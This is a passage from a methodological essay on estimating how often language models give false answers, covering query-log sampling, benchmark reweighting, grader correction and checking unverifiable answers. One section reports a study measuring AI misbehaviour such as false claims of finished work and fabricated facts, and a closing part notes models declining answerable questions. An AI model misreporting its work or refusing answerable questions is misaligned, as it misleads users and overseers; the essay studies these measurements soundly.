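The sum runs over the distinct questions in the sample. For each one, *f* is how often people asked it, *e* is 1 if the model answered wrongly and 0 otherwise, and π is the question's chance of entering the sample. Dividing the total by the number of questions in the log gives the error rate. A question asked 1,000 times with a 50% chance of selection stands for 2,000 askings, as does a question asked twice with a one in 1,000 chance.

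When a question's chance of being sampled, π, is proportional to how often users ask it, *f*, each sampled question represents the same number of user queries, so an unweighted average is correct. But π can't exceed 1, and very common questions would need it to. In the T-Online log, people entered the average query in the top segment about 190,000 times, so a random sample of 1,000 searches would contain it about six times. The tester can always include such a question and weight it by its share of the traffic.

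All these standard errors are valid only if the questions are independent, but one person's questions often resemble each other. If a tester takes ten questions from each of 100 users, and outcomes on the same user's questions have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 questions are only as informative as about 530 independent ones. Taking one question per user avoids most of this loss, but the tester must then give heavy users more weight if the target population counts every question.

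### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose half of users' questions are about famous subjects, 30% are about less familiar ones and 20% are about obscure ones, and a tester can check at most 1,000 answers.

| Subjects | Share of questions | Error rate | Expected number in a simple random sample | Optimal number | Standard error of the group's rate with the optimal number |
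|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 50% | 2% | 500 | 303 | 0.8 points |
| Less familiar | 30% | 8% | 300 | 352 | 1.4 points |
| Obscure | 20% | 20% | 200 | 346 | 2.2 points |

The overall error rate is 1.0 + 2.4 + 4.0 = 7.4%. Its standard error is 0.83 percentage points with a simple random sample and 0.73 with the optimal number of questions from each group (these add up to 1,001 because of rounding). A simple random sample would need about 1,280 questions to be equally precise. The tester can get most of this benefit without knowing the error rates in advance, since taking a third of the questions from each group also gives a standard error of 0.73.

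Suppose the shares are wrong, and users ask 35% of their questions about famous subjects, 30% about less familiar ones and 35% about obscure ones. The true error rate is then 10.1%, so the estimate is 2.7 points too low, nearly four times its standard error. Checking 10,000 answers instead of 1,000 would reduce the standard error to 0.23 points but leave the 2.7-point mistake unchanged.

A tester with access to the log can easily avoid this mistake by sorting 1,000 random entries into the three groups, which requires no fact-checking. Uncertainty about the groups' shares would raise the overall standard error only from 0.73 to 0.76 points. Testers without access have to guess the shares. Companies that hold the logs could therefore improve outside estimates more by publishing the three percentages than testers could by writing thousands of extra questions.

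### Keeping the sample current

A sample of user questions becomes less representative over time. Astrakhantsev and colleagues estimate that a set of search queries becomes stale after two or three months. If developers also use the set to decide which changes to release, they will tune the product to those queries, and its measured quality will be too high. Drawing a new sample for each evaluation solves both problems but requires people to label nearly every query in it.

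Baeza-Yates's *Incremental Sampling of Query Logs* (2015) introduced a simple technique for building a sample in increments. According to Paper Digest's *SIGIR 2015 Highlights*, the samples match the original distribution of queries well. *Analysis of large data logs* (2002) applied Poisson sampling to queries from the search engine Excite. With this method, a program keeps or drops each entry independently of the others, so it can process a log as the entries arrive.

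The method of Astrakhantsev and colleagues gives each query a permanent random number. Each month, the program recalculates the scores using the latest counts and again selects the queries with the highest scores. Most queries stay in the sample because their random numbers haven't changed, but new queries can enter and abandoned ones drop out. To prevent overfitting, the program can also replace a set fraction of the random numbers each month.

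The researchers simulated monthly sampling on Bing logs from 2019 and 2020, using samples of 1,000 queries. For web search, independent samples from consecutive months shared 3.1% of their queries on average. The overlap was 95.1% with permanent random numbers and 77.0% when a fifth of those numbers were replaced each month.

Astrakhantsev and colleagues warn that replacing part of a weighted sample with a fresh draw can bias it. Popular queries tend to appear in both the part that was kept and the new draw, and ignoring these duplicates skews the sample towards rare queries.

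With a factuality benchmark built this way, the tester would reuse most of the stored answers from month to month but would have to recheck any that change, such as opening hours. The tester would also have to keep the questions private so that developers don't train models on them, since any question can return to the sample later.

### Repairing an existing benchmark

Testers who know what users ask can make an existing benchmark more representative by reweighting its groups, as in the river example, without writing new questions. If 60% of users' questions were about the head, 30% about the torso and 10% about the tail, GPT-4's reweighted accuracy on Head-to-Tail would be 36.1%, compared with the published 30.9%.

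Reweighting makes a score less precise when the benchmark has few questions in an important group. Suppose it has 900 questions about famous subjects and 100 about obscure ones, but users ask about both equally often. Each question about an obscure subject then counts nine times as much as one about a famous subject. As a rough measure of precision, statisticians calculate the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 360, so the score is about as precise as one from 360 evenly weighted questions.

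Weighting can't make up for a group of questions that a benchmark leaves out entirely. Those questions had no chance of selection, so the inverse-probability formula would give them a weight of 1 divided by 0. Suppose a fifth of users' questions are about local businesses, a benchmark has none, and the model gets 90% right on everything else. Its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 72% to 92%, and only testing it on local businesses could narrow the range.

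Reweighting by group also can't undo adversarial filtering, because the questions left in each group are harder than the ones people usually ask.

Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *MixEval*, took a different approach and matched existing benchmark questions to real ones:

1. They trained a model to find questions and requests in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and it found 2 million.
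2. GPT-4 Turbo removed false detections and requests that involved images or other media.
3. A program turned each remaining request, and each question in a pool of 18 benchmarks that included TriviaQA, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. For each request, the program selected the benchmark question with the most similar numbers, subject to a limit on the length of any accompanying text.

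The resulting benchmark has 4,000 questions with known answers, and the researchers can produce a new version by starting from a different batch of web requests. Models' scores varied little between versions, with a standard deviation of 0.36 on a scale of 0 to 100, although 85% of the questions appeared in only one version.

Ni and colleagues compared the resulting ranking of models with the one on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The correlation was 0.93, higher than for any established benchmark they examined. This is good evidence that matching improves rankings of general ability, but it doesn't show that MixEval estimates the share of false answers correctly, because Chatbot Arena's voters may not notice a false answer. Ni and colleagues also found that Chatbot Arena's users ask an unusually large share of technical questions.

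Matching by meaning mostly preserves topics, but it does not control for fame, so a request about a local football club might match a TriviaQA question about Manchester United. The program will also find a "most similar" question even when no benchmark has a good match for the request. A version for factuality could match on both topic and popularity, reject poor matches and publish the share of requests left unmatched.

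### Saving human checks

Checking an answer properly can take several minutes, so testers want to learn as much as possible from each check. Active testing focuses on the most informative answers. A program predicts how likely each answer is to be wrong, and testers check the likely errors more often. They then weight each checked answer by the inverse of its probability of being selected, to correct for the uneven sampling.

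Suppose a program flags 1,000 of 10,000 answers as suspicious, and 40% of those are wrong, compared with 1% of the other 9,000. The overall error rate is 4.9%. If people check 500 answers at random, the standard error is about 0.97 points. If they check 177 of the suspicious answers and 323 of the rest, it falls to about 0.62 points. Checking at random would take more than 1,200 answers to be that precise.

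Search researchers developed closely related methods to reduce the work of judging whether documents are relevant to a query. Aslam, Pavlu and Yilmaz's *A Sampling Technique for Efficiently Estimating Measures of Query Retrieval Performance* proposed one for collections in which people have judged only some of the documents. *Active Sampling for Large-scale Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2017) combines active selection of documents with the Horvitz-Thompson estimator.

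Active testing works badly if the program assigns high confidence to wrong answers. An answer with a one in 1,000 chance of selection counts 1,000 times when it is selected, so a single unexpected error can distort the estimate. Cheang and colleagues found that detection methods often missed errors about famous subjects, so these errors are a particular risk. Setting a minimum chance of selection for every answer limits how much any one answer can distort the estimate.

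Prediction-powered inference uses an automatic grader on a large set of answers and human checks on a small random part of it:

error rate = grader's rate on all answers + (human rate − grader's rate on the checked answers)

The part in brackets corrects the grader's average mistake. Suppose a grader marks 6% of 20,000 answers as wrong. People check 500 of them and find that the grader missed an error in 1.5% and raised a false alarm in 0.5%. The corrected estimate is 6 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 7%, with a standard error of about 0.65 points. The 500 human checks alone would give a standard error of 1.14 points, so using the grader improves precision as much as about 1,000 extra human checks would.

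The benefit disappears if the grader is poor. If it disagreed with people on a quarter of the answers in this example, as OpenAI's grader did on claims in the GPT-5 production test, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, which is higher than it would be without the grader. Refined versions of the method give less weight to an unreliable grader.

### Which log to sample from

Each available sampling frame leaves out some of the questions that people ask chatbots.

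| Sampling frame | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AOL search log, 2006 | Three months of real searches | Twenty years old, and people phrase searches differently from chatbot questions |
| Archive Query Log | 356 million queries from many search engines | Counts depend on which pages web archives saved |
| Autocomplete suggestions | Current and open to anyone | The search engine decides what to suggest |
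| WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M | Whole conversations that researchers can read | Old, and the users chose to take part |
| Donated ChatGPT histories | Everything a person asked, including personal matters | Few participants, often people who do paid online work |
| Company traffic | Complete and current, with true frequencies | Outsiders can't inspect it |

The AOL query log is still used despite its age and the controversy over its users' privacy. *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies* (2024) keeps only the log's distinct queries, and only those whose words all appear in the document collection under study. Those choices suited the study, but in a factuality benchmark they would remove information about how often each query was made and exclude many rare names.

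*The Archive Query Log* (Reimer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 years of archived search result pages and covers many search engines. However, a page may be archived because somebody linked to it, so how often a query appears in the log is a poor guide to how often people searched for it.

Bar-Yossef and Gurevich's *Mining Search Engine Query Logs via Suggestion Sampling* describes a way to study a search engine's query log without access to it. The algorithms repeatedly query the public autocomplete feature to sample its suggestions, either uniformly or in proportion to popularity. This is more systematic than typing in a few words and copying the suggestions, but it can't sample queries that the search engine never suggests, including most questions about private matters.

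Public collections of chats come closest to what a tester needs, but their users are unusual. WildChat has about 200,000 users and LMSYS-Chat-1M about 210,000, according to Ni and colleagues. The topics in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, were closer to those of requests on web pages, which Ni and colleagues attribute to ChatGPT's much larger user base. That is plausible, but people rarely share embarrassing or dull conversations or post private questions on web pages, so the two could be similar because both leave out the same questions.

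Testers can also recruit a panel. In *Query Logs Alone are not Enough*, Grimes, Tang and Russell compared Google's logs with field studies and with panels whose searches they could record in more detail. Panel members can also tell researchers what they wanted to know, which no log contains. Lewandowski's judges saw only the queries and had to guess what the searchers wanted.

### How well public chats predict production behaviour

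OpenAI has tested one of these public collections, WildChat, against its own traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 random WildChat conversations. GPT-5 Thinking then labelled the replies for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour, such as harassment, false claims of finished work and fabricated facts. The researchers compared the rates of these behaviours with estimates from at least about 200,000 production conversations per model.

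The predictions were roughly right in scale, differing from the production rates by an average factor of 3.6 across the misalignment categories, which exclude harmful content. When the researchers hid the models' reasoning from the grader, because outside testers usually can't see it, the factor rose only to 4.0. Across all categories, 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the production rates. Rates from WildChat and production had a correlation of 0.65. The two sources' rankings of the models on each kind of behaviour had an average correlation of 0.57.

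This is impressive given that the conversations were two to three years old and the production rates varied by a factor of about 10,000. Testers benefit from knowing whether a failure happens once in 100 conversations or once in 100,000. The related paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), also concludes that public chats can give outside researchers useful estimates of misbehaviour in production.

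The results are much less encouraging for factuality. Fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty are among six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most connected to agentic use, in which a model carries out tasks with tools. Predictions from public chats had errors about 37 times as large for these six categories, as a group, as for the others. The study does not give a separate figure for fabricated facts, so the error for that category may be larger or smaller.

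Even an error of a factor of 3.6 is too large for a factuality score. If 5% of replies on WildChat contained a false statement, the production rate could easily be 1.4% or 18%. The category of fabricated facts also may not include ordinary mistakes, such as an outdated closing time. The study did not compare the subjects of the questions either, so WildChat might match production on the rate of some failure but have quite different shares of famous and obscure subjects.

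About two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll call for newer public collections that companies validate against their private data. For factuality, companies should compare the popularity of the subjects and the rate of false claims in each popularity group.

### Sampling without exposing users

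Companies have good reasons not to publish their users' questions. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and relatives, and a few details can identify someone even without a name. But a tester may not need the questions themselves.

A company could publish a table showing the share of factual questions by topic and subject popularity. For example, the table might show that 4% of questions were health questions about subjects with fewer than 1,000 page views a month. To protect individuals, the company could round the numbers, merge very small groups or add random noise. Outside testers could then match their own mix of questions to these shares.

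The table should give totals for each band of popularity, including subjects with no page, rather than list the most popular subjects. A list would have to omit anything that only a few people asked about, including the obscure subjects that testers know least about. Lewandowski notes that search companies also heavily filter their published lists of popular queries, for instance to remove adult content.

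Another option is to publish rewritten questions. A question about the closing time of one café could become the same question about a similar café in another town, with people's names and other identifying details changed. The replacement has to be as obscure and as well documented as the original, or the question's difficulty will change. Models that rewrite text also tend to correct spelling and supply missing context. To measure the effect of rewriting, the company could test models on both versions internally and publish the difference in accuracy.

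The most reliable option is an audit inside the company. An outside organisation would write the sampling plan and grading rules before seeing any results. Company staff or approved auditors would then run the test on real questions and release only the error rate and uncertainty for each group. Sheahan and Carroll published aggregate rates without releasing private conversations, but they work for the company they studied. An independent auditor would also need to inspect the sampling code, since a filter that removes difficult or sensitive questions could lower the error rate without outsiders noticing.

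### Easy questions and rare dangers

One objection to representative sampling is that most real questions are too easy to separate strong models. Suppose one model gets 2% of users' questions wrong and another 1.5%. On separate samples of 1,000 questions, the half-point difference is smaller than its standard error of 0.6 points. Each model would need about 5,300 questions for that difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Giving both models the same questions would reduce the number needed, but hard questions would reveal a difference with far fewer.

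Ranking systems against each other requires a different sample from measuring how reliable they are. Carterette, Pavlu and colleagues studied this in *If I Had a Million Queries*, using 25 runs of search systems on 784 queries. They calculated how many queries were needed for real differences between systems to account for 95% of the relevant variation. With one method of estimating quality, stable rankings needed 83 queries and stable scores needed 204. With another, they needed 102 and 129. A deliberately unbalanced mix of queries also separated the systems slightly better than an even one.

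MixEval has a harder version, for which the researchers chose 1,000 questions whose topics would still resemble those of real requests. Its ranking of models has a 0.96 correlation with Chatbot Arena's, slightly higher than the full version's. By contrast, Ni and colleagues found that Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, leaned strongly towards technical topics.

A single benchmark can both distinguish between strong models and estimate the error rate in real use if its builders keep a random sample of the easy questions instead of removing them all. Suppose they keep every question that a filter model gets wrong and a random tenth of those it gets right. The unweighted set is hard enough to distinguish between strong models. If each easy question counts ten times, the weighted score also estimates the error rate in real use, although less precisely than a random sample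 of the same size would. If the builders discard all the easy questions, later weighting cannot recover this estimate.

A more serious objection is that the questions where wrong answers do the most harm may be rare. Suppose one question in 1,000 is about an urgent medical or legal matter. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about one such question. If the model got half of such questions wrong, its overall error rate would rise by at most 0.05 percentage points, and a tester who relied on the average would miss the problem.

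Random sampling is also inefficient at finding rare failures. If 1,000 random questions produce no example of some failure, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. ChatGPT received roughly 600 million information-seeking messages a day in mid-2025, so that rate would mean 1.8 million failures a day. Sheahan and Carroll's 100,000 conversations would have a 95% chance of including at least one case of a failure only if its rate were 0.003% or more.

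Dangerous questions therefore need a group of their own. The tester could search the log for them, draw 200 and report their error rate separately. For a total that reflects harm, each group's share and error rate can be multiplied by the harm an average error does:

expected harm per question = Σ *W* × *p* × harm per error

If the model gets 5% of both ordinary and urgent questions wrong, and an error on an urgent question does 1,000 times as much harm, urgent questions account for about half of the expected harm even though they are only 0.1% of the total. The factor of 1,000 is a value judgement, but publishing the error rate for each group lets readers recalculate the total with a different factor.

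## How can answers be checked when no reference page exists?

A random sample of users' questions will include some that can't be checked against any public page, such as when a particular café closes or whether somebody's neighbour has moved out. Testers usually discard these questions. Most of them are about obscure, local or personal subjects, so discarding them biases the sample towards famous subjects.

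### Where the evidence runs out

*LLMpedia* shows how quickly public evidence becomes scarce as a model moves from one subject to the next. In the study, GPT-5-mini wrote an article about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then articles about the subjects it linked to, and so on. Wikipedia had a page for all ten sampled subjects one link away from Bush, but for only 102 of the 200 sampled six links away. Even among subjects with a page, the share of claims that the checker could neither confirm nor refute rose from 4% to 43%. The checker never refuted more than 2%.

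The researchers conclude that the model did not make more false claims about the more remote subjects. But for subjects six links out, the checker confirmed 56% of claims, refuted 1% and left the other 43% unresolved. Even if every confirmation and refutation was right, the share of true claims could be anywhere from 56% to 99%.

Finding more pages doesn't always help, because pages can be out of date or contradict each other. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that systems mostly scored 0.20 or less out of 1 at recognising conflicting evidence. On scientific and informal claims, language models also overused the label "not enough information" when a search had returned only loosely related pages. Searches about obscure subjects often return such pages.

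Shared names also make checking harder, because a search may return evidence about a different subject with the same name. Braslavski and colleagues partly avoided this by also collecting the Wikipedia pages that link to an obscure entity's own page, since each link points to one entity. *LLMpedia* has no such protection and merges subjects with exactly the same name, so an American town listed only as "Dresden" is lost if the German city is already there.

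Other facts have never been on any page. The user may be the only person who knows which medicines they take or which café they mean, and a checker who sees just the question can't find out.

### What happens when testers drop these questions

Zhao and colleagues removed entities from WildHallucinations if no usable web page remained after cleaning. They also excluded pages on platforms that require a login, which may be the only places where a small business posts its details. Similarly, in *LLMpedia*, 28.2% of 433 subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover had no usable evidence on the 133 websites that the researchers had approved. The researchers acknowledge that this may tilt the results towards better-documented subjects.

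Braslavski and colleagues excluded short or incomplete Wikipedia pages, which removed at least 57% of river pages, 12% of car pages and 8% of disaster pages. They describe the resulting bias towards popular entities as modest. Because they fixed the size of each popularity tier, most of the bias is probably within the tail, where the obscure rivers that remain are the better-documented ones.

Answers that can't be checked can affect a score. Suppose a tester samples 1,000 questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones, and can't check 200 of the answers.

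| | Famous | Obscure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions sampled | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Answers nobody could check | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Wrong answers found | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Error rate among checked answers | 2.9% | 11.0% | 6.0% |
| Lowest possible error rate | 2.8% | 6.8% | 4.8% |
| Highest possible error rate | 4.8% | 44.8% | 24.8% |

Dropping the unchecked answers cuts the obscure share of the sample from 50% to 39%. Reweighting to restore the original shares would raise the error rate from 6.0% to 6.9%. But this assumes that the model did as well on the obscure questions that nobody could check as on the obscure ones that were checked, and it may well have done worse.

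The bounds don't need that assumption. If *u* is the share of answers that nobody could check and *e* is the error rate among the rest, then

lowest possible rate = (1 − *u*) × *e*

highest possible rate = (1 − *u*) × *e* + *u*

The error rate is lowest if every unchecked answer was right and highest if every one was wrong. These two rates always differ by *u*, the share of answers left unchecked, so a larger sample would not narrow the range. To narrow it, the tester has to settle some of the unchecked answers by other means.

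The tester can settle a random sample of the 200 instead of all of them. Suppose researchers pick 50 at random, check them by telephone, and find that 15 of the answers were wrong. The estimated error rate is then 4.8% + (20% × 30%) = 10.8%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. If ten of the 50 calls had failed to settle the question, the estimate would still be a range, but about 4 points wide instead of 20.

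### How often automatic graders are wrong

Even when evidence exists, the software that compares it with an answer makes mistakes. Zhao and colleagues reviewed by hand the claims that their checker had marked as unsupported in paragraphs about 50 random entities. The share of these claims that were not in fact errors ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 27% for Llama-3-70B. In some cases the checker had not retrieved the supporting passage, and in others it had misread it. For example, it rejected a claim that the Canon EOS R3 camera's screen has 4.2 million dots, although the page gave the number as 4,200,000. The researchers reviewed only rejected claims, so they did not measure how many errors the checker missed.

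Giordano and Razniewski found a similar problem with claims that their checker could neither confirm nor contradict. For example, it could not confirm that Derozio Memorial College is in Rajarhat, a part of Kolkata, because the passages it had retrieved gave the college's location only as Kolkata.

In OpenAI's GPT-5 production test, people disagreed with the automated grader on a quarter of claims. When OpenAI inspected these disagreements, it found that the grader tended to be right, catching errors that people had missed. Hurried human judgements are therefore a poor standard for correcting a good grader. A review by an independent person who didn't know which verdicts came from the software would be more convincing than OpenAI's own inspection.

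Two graders can also give very different error rates for the same answers. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) audits Reddit Answers, which writes answers from Reddit users' comments. Of 2,000 claims, one automatic checker marked 28.8% as unsupported and another marked 11.0%. Both marked the same 8.7%. The study concludes that the true rate can't be determined from these figures. Both checkers found the most unsupported claims in finance, so the study suggests that the ranking of topics may be more reliable than the rates. This would hold only if the checkers were about equally accurate on every topic.

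Graders are probably less accurate on obscure subjects than on famous ones. *CREATE* (2026), a test of creativity, used a language model to judge whether statements linking people, places and works were true. The model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true statements and on false ones, was 0.86. Its most common errors included misjudging little-known entities. For example, it judged that there was no record of a musician named Rick McPhail. Web search would help but would not remove the problem, because the grader would still depend on what it finds.

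As the river results showed, changing the evidence can change the score even when the answers stay the same. In the disaster test by Braslavski and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard never reached hurricane strength. The checker found no support for this on the storm's own page or in the search results, but found it in pages that link to the storm's page. For obscure car models, however, adding search results lowered GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.59, and adding linking pages lowered it to 0.55. The researchers collected linking pages only for obscure subjects, so using them in the main comparison would have meant checking famous and obscure subjects by different methods.

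### Correcting the grader in each popularity group

A grader that is less accurate on obscure subjects can create a false gap in measured accuracy between famous and obscure subjects. In the invented example below, 5% of the model's claims are false in both groups, but the grader rejects more true claims about obscure subjects.

| | Famous | Obscure |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 5% | 5% |
| False claims that the grader catches | 90% | 90% |
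| True claims that it wrongly rejects | 2% | 10% |
| Error rate that it reports | 6.4% | 14.0% |
| After a separate correction for each group | 5% | 5% |
| After one shared correction | 0.5% | 9.5% |

The corrections use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts to automatic graders:

true error rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

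The false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that the grader rejects, and the catch rate is the share of false claims it rejects. Testers estimate both from a random subsample that people check by hand. For obscure subjects in the table, the estimated share of false claims is (14 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 5%. The shared correction uses the average false-alarm rate of 6% for both groups, which widens the spurious gap between them from 7.6 points to 9.0.

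Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same danger when comparing models. Fiedler measured a judge's quality by its catch rate minus its false-alarm rate, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. In one comparison, applying a single correction to both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. The same arithmetic applies when comparing famous and obscure subjects, so each popularity group needs its own hand-checked subsample.

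The formula also becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because it then divides by a small number. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) simulated a grader that was right only 60% of the time and found that the formula's uncertainty intervals were about ten times as wide as those from a refined form of prediction-powered inference. Testers can apply the refined method within each group too.

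*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 hand-labelled items, because corrections to an LLM grader's scores can do badly with very few labels. Fifteen is too few when errors are rare. If 5% of claims are false, a random sample of 15 will contain no false claims 46% of the time, making it impossible to estimate what share of false claims the grader catches. In a case study in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), 100 hand-labelled conversations combined with a grader were as informative as 143 to 157 hand-labelled conversations alone. With 100 labels and a 5% error rate, a similar gain for obscure subjects would reduce the standard error from 2.2 percentage points to about 1.8.

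The people who check the subsample need better evidence than the grader had. In *LLMpedia*, a human annotator reviewed 99 of the grader's Wikipedia-based verdicts and judged that 24 claims contradicted the evidence, while the grader had judged that 33 did. This review is a useful test of whether the grader interpreted the evidence correctly, but it can't show whether an unverifiable claim was true, because the annotator saw the same evidence.

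### Finding the truth elsewhere

Some tests check only whether an answer is plausible. A rubric for business records in *LocalSearchBench* (2025) accepts a phone number if it has the right number of digits, and opening hours if they are in a valid format and suit the type of business. An invented closing time of 6 pm for a café would pass.

A firm's own website is better evidence, but many sites lack the required fact. In *AX is the New AEO*, Finder, Elovic and colleagues (2026) had AI agents answer questions about the prices, features and setup of 1,056 businesses. They graded accuracy for only 131, whose websites provided facts to check the answers against. The researchers work for ora, a company that rates how easily AI agents can read websites. They report that answers built from a firm's own site were 41% more accurate than others. This advantage may come partly from the grading, because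 an answer from a more current page elsewhere would be marked wrong if the firm's site was out of date.

For other facts, testers have to go beyond the web pages that a model or grader would normally find.

| Source | Facts it can settle | Cost | Consent | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official registers | Licences, company directors, election rules | Low per fact, but each register needs its own search | Rarely needed for public records | Only what the law requires; updates may lag |
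| Phone calls | Opening hours, prices, stock | A few minutes each | Callers should explain the purpose | Closed or busy firms don't answer |
| Site visits | Notices, access, whether a place still exists | Travel and staff time | Needed on private premises | Testers favour places that are easy to reach |
| Local experts | Place names, customs, local history | Fees, ideally for two experts per question | Experts must not pass on confidences | They know prominent local subjects best |
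| Users | Their own circumstances | Recruitment and payment | Needed from the user and from anyone else the question concerns | Volunteers are unusual, and people misremember or hide things |

An official register can be reliable and still not contain the fact a user needs. A company's registered office, for example, may be its accountant's address, which doesn't help a customer find the shop. For facts that change, the date matters as much as the source. Someone who calls a café in December and learns that it closes at four can't tell whether an answer from October was wrong without also asking when the hours last changed.

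Users are often the only source for personal facts. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) recruited 303 residents of the European Union to test what GPT-4o would generate about them. The model was at least 60% accurate on 11 of 50 features, including gender, hair colour and languages spoken. A model can guess some of these from a name, so high accuracy doesn't show that it has learned anything about the person. Staufer and Morehouse point out that GPT-4o correctly predicted blue eyes even though brown is the most common eye colour worldwide. However, blue eyes are much more common in parts of Europe. A fairer test would compare the model's answers with guesses based only on the person's name and country.

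Such tests also raise privacy questions because they send names to the company that runs the model. Seventy-two percent of participants wanted control over what models generate about their names. Participants can't consent for other people, so testers need to get those people's consent before asking about them, or ask about invented people instead.

Users who ask a question because they don't know the answer can't immediately judge the response. A tester could contact them a few days later to ask, for example, whether a café was open or a form was accepted. By then, users who acted on a wrong answer would have had a chance to discover the mistake, but those who never acted on it still wouldn't know.

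### When declining to answer is correct

When neither the model nor a careful checker can find any evidence, testers should accept a response as correct if it declines to answer or suggests who might know. If the model gives a specific closing time without evidence, the answer is a guess. If a phone call later confirms that time, the tester should record both that the answer was true and that the model had no basis for it.

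To apply this rule, testers have to decide which questions lack evidence before they see the model's answers. Two people could search separately for a fixed time and record where they looked. A quick search isn't enough to show that evidence is lacking. In the LongFact and FActScore tests, OpenAI limited its grader to three web searches per claim and let it answer "unsure". With so few searches, the grader is more likely to be unsure about claims on obscure subjects, so that answer doesn't show that the model should have declined.

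The entities that Zhao and colleagues discarded for lack of a web page would have suited such a test, since they came from real conversations. But the researchers would have needed a better way to detect abstentions. They looked for stock phrases, including "Unfortunately," so the reply "Unfortunately, the café closes at four" could count as a refusal.

Testers should report how often a model declines questions without evidence and how often it declines equally obscure questions with documented answers, since a model can also be too cautious. OpenAI tested its models on AbstentionBench, a set of questions that are unanswerable, badly posed or missing information. GPT-5's reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, declined 53% of the questions it should have declined, and o3 declined 44%. For this benchmark, OpenAI doesn't report how often either model declined questions it could have answered.
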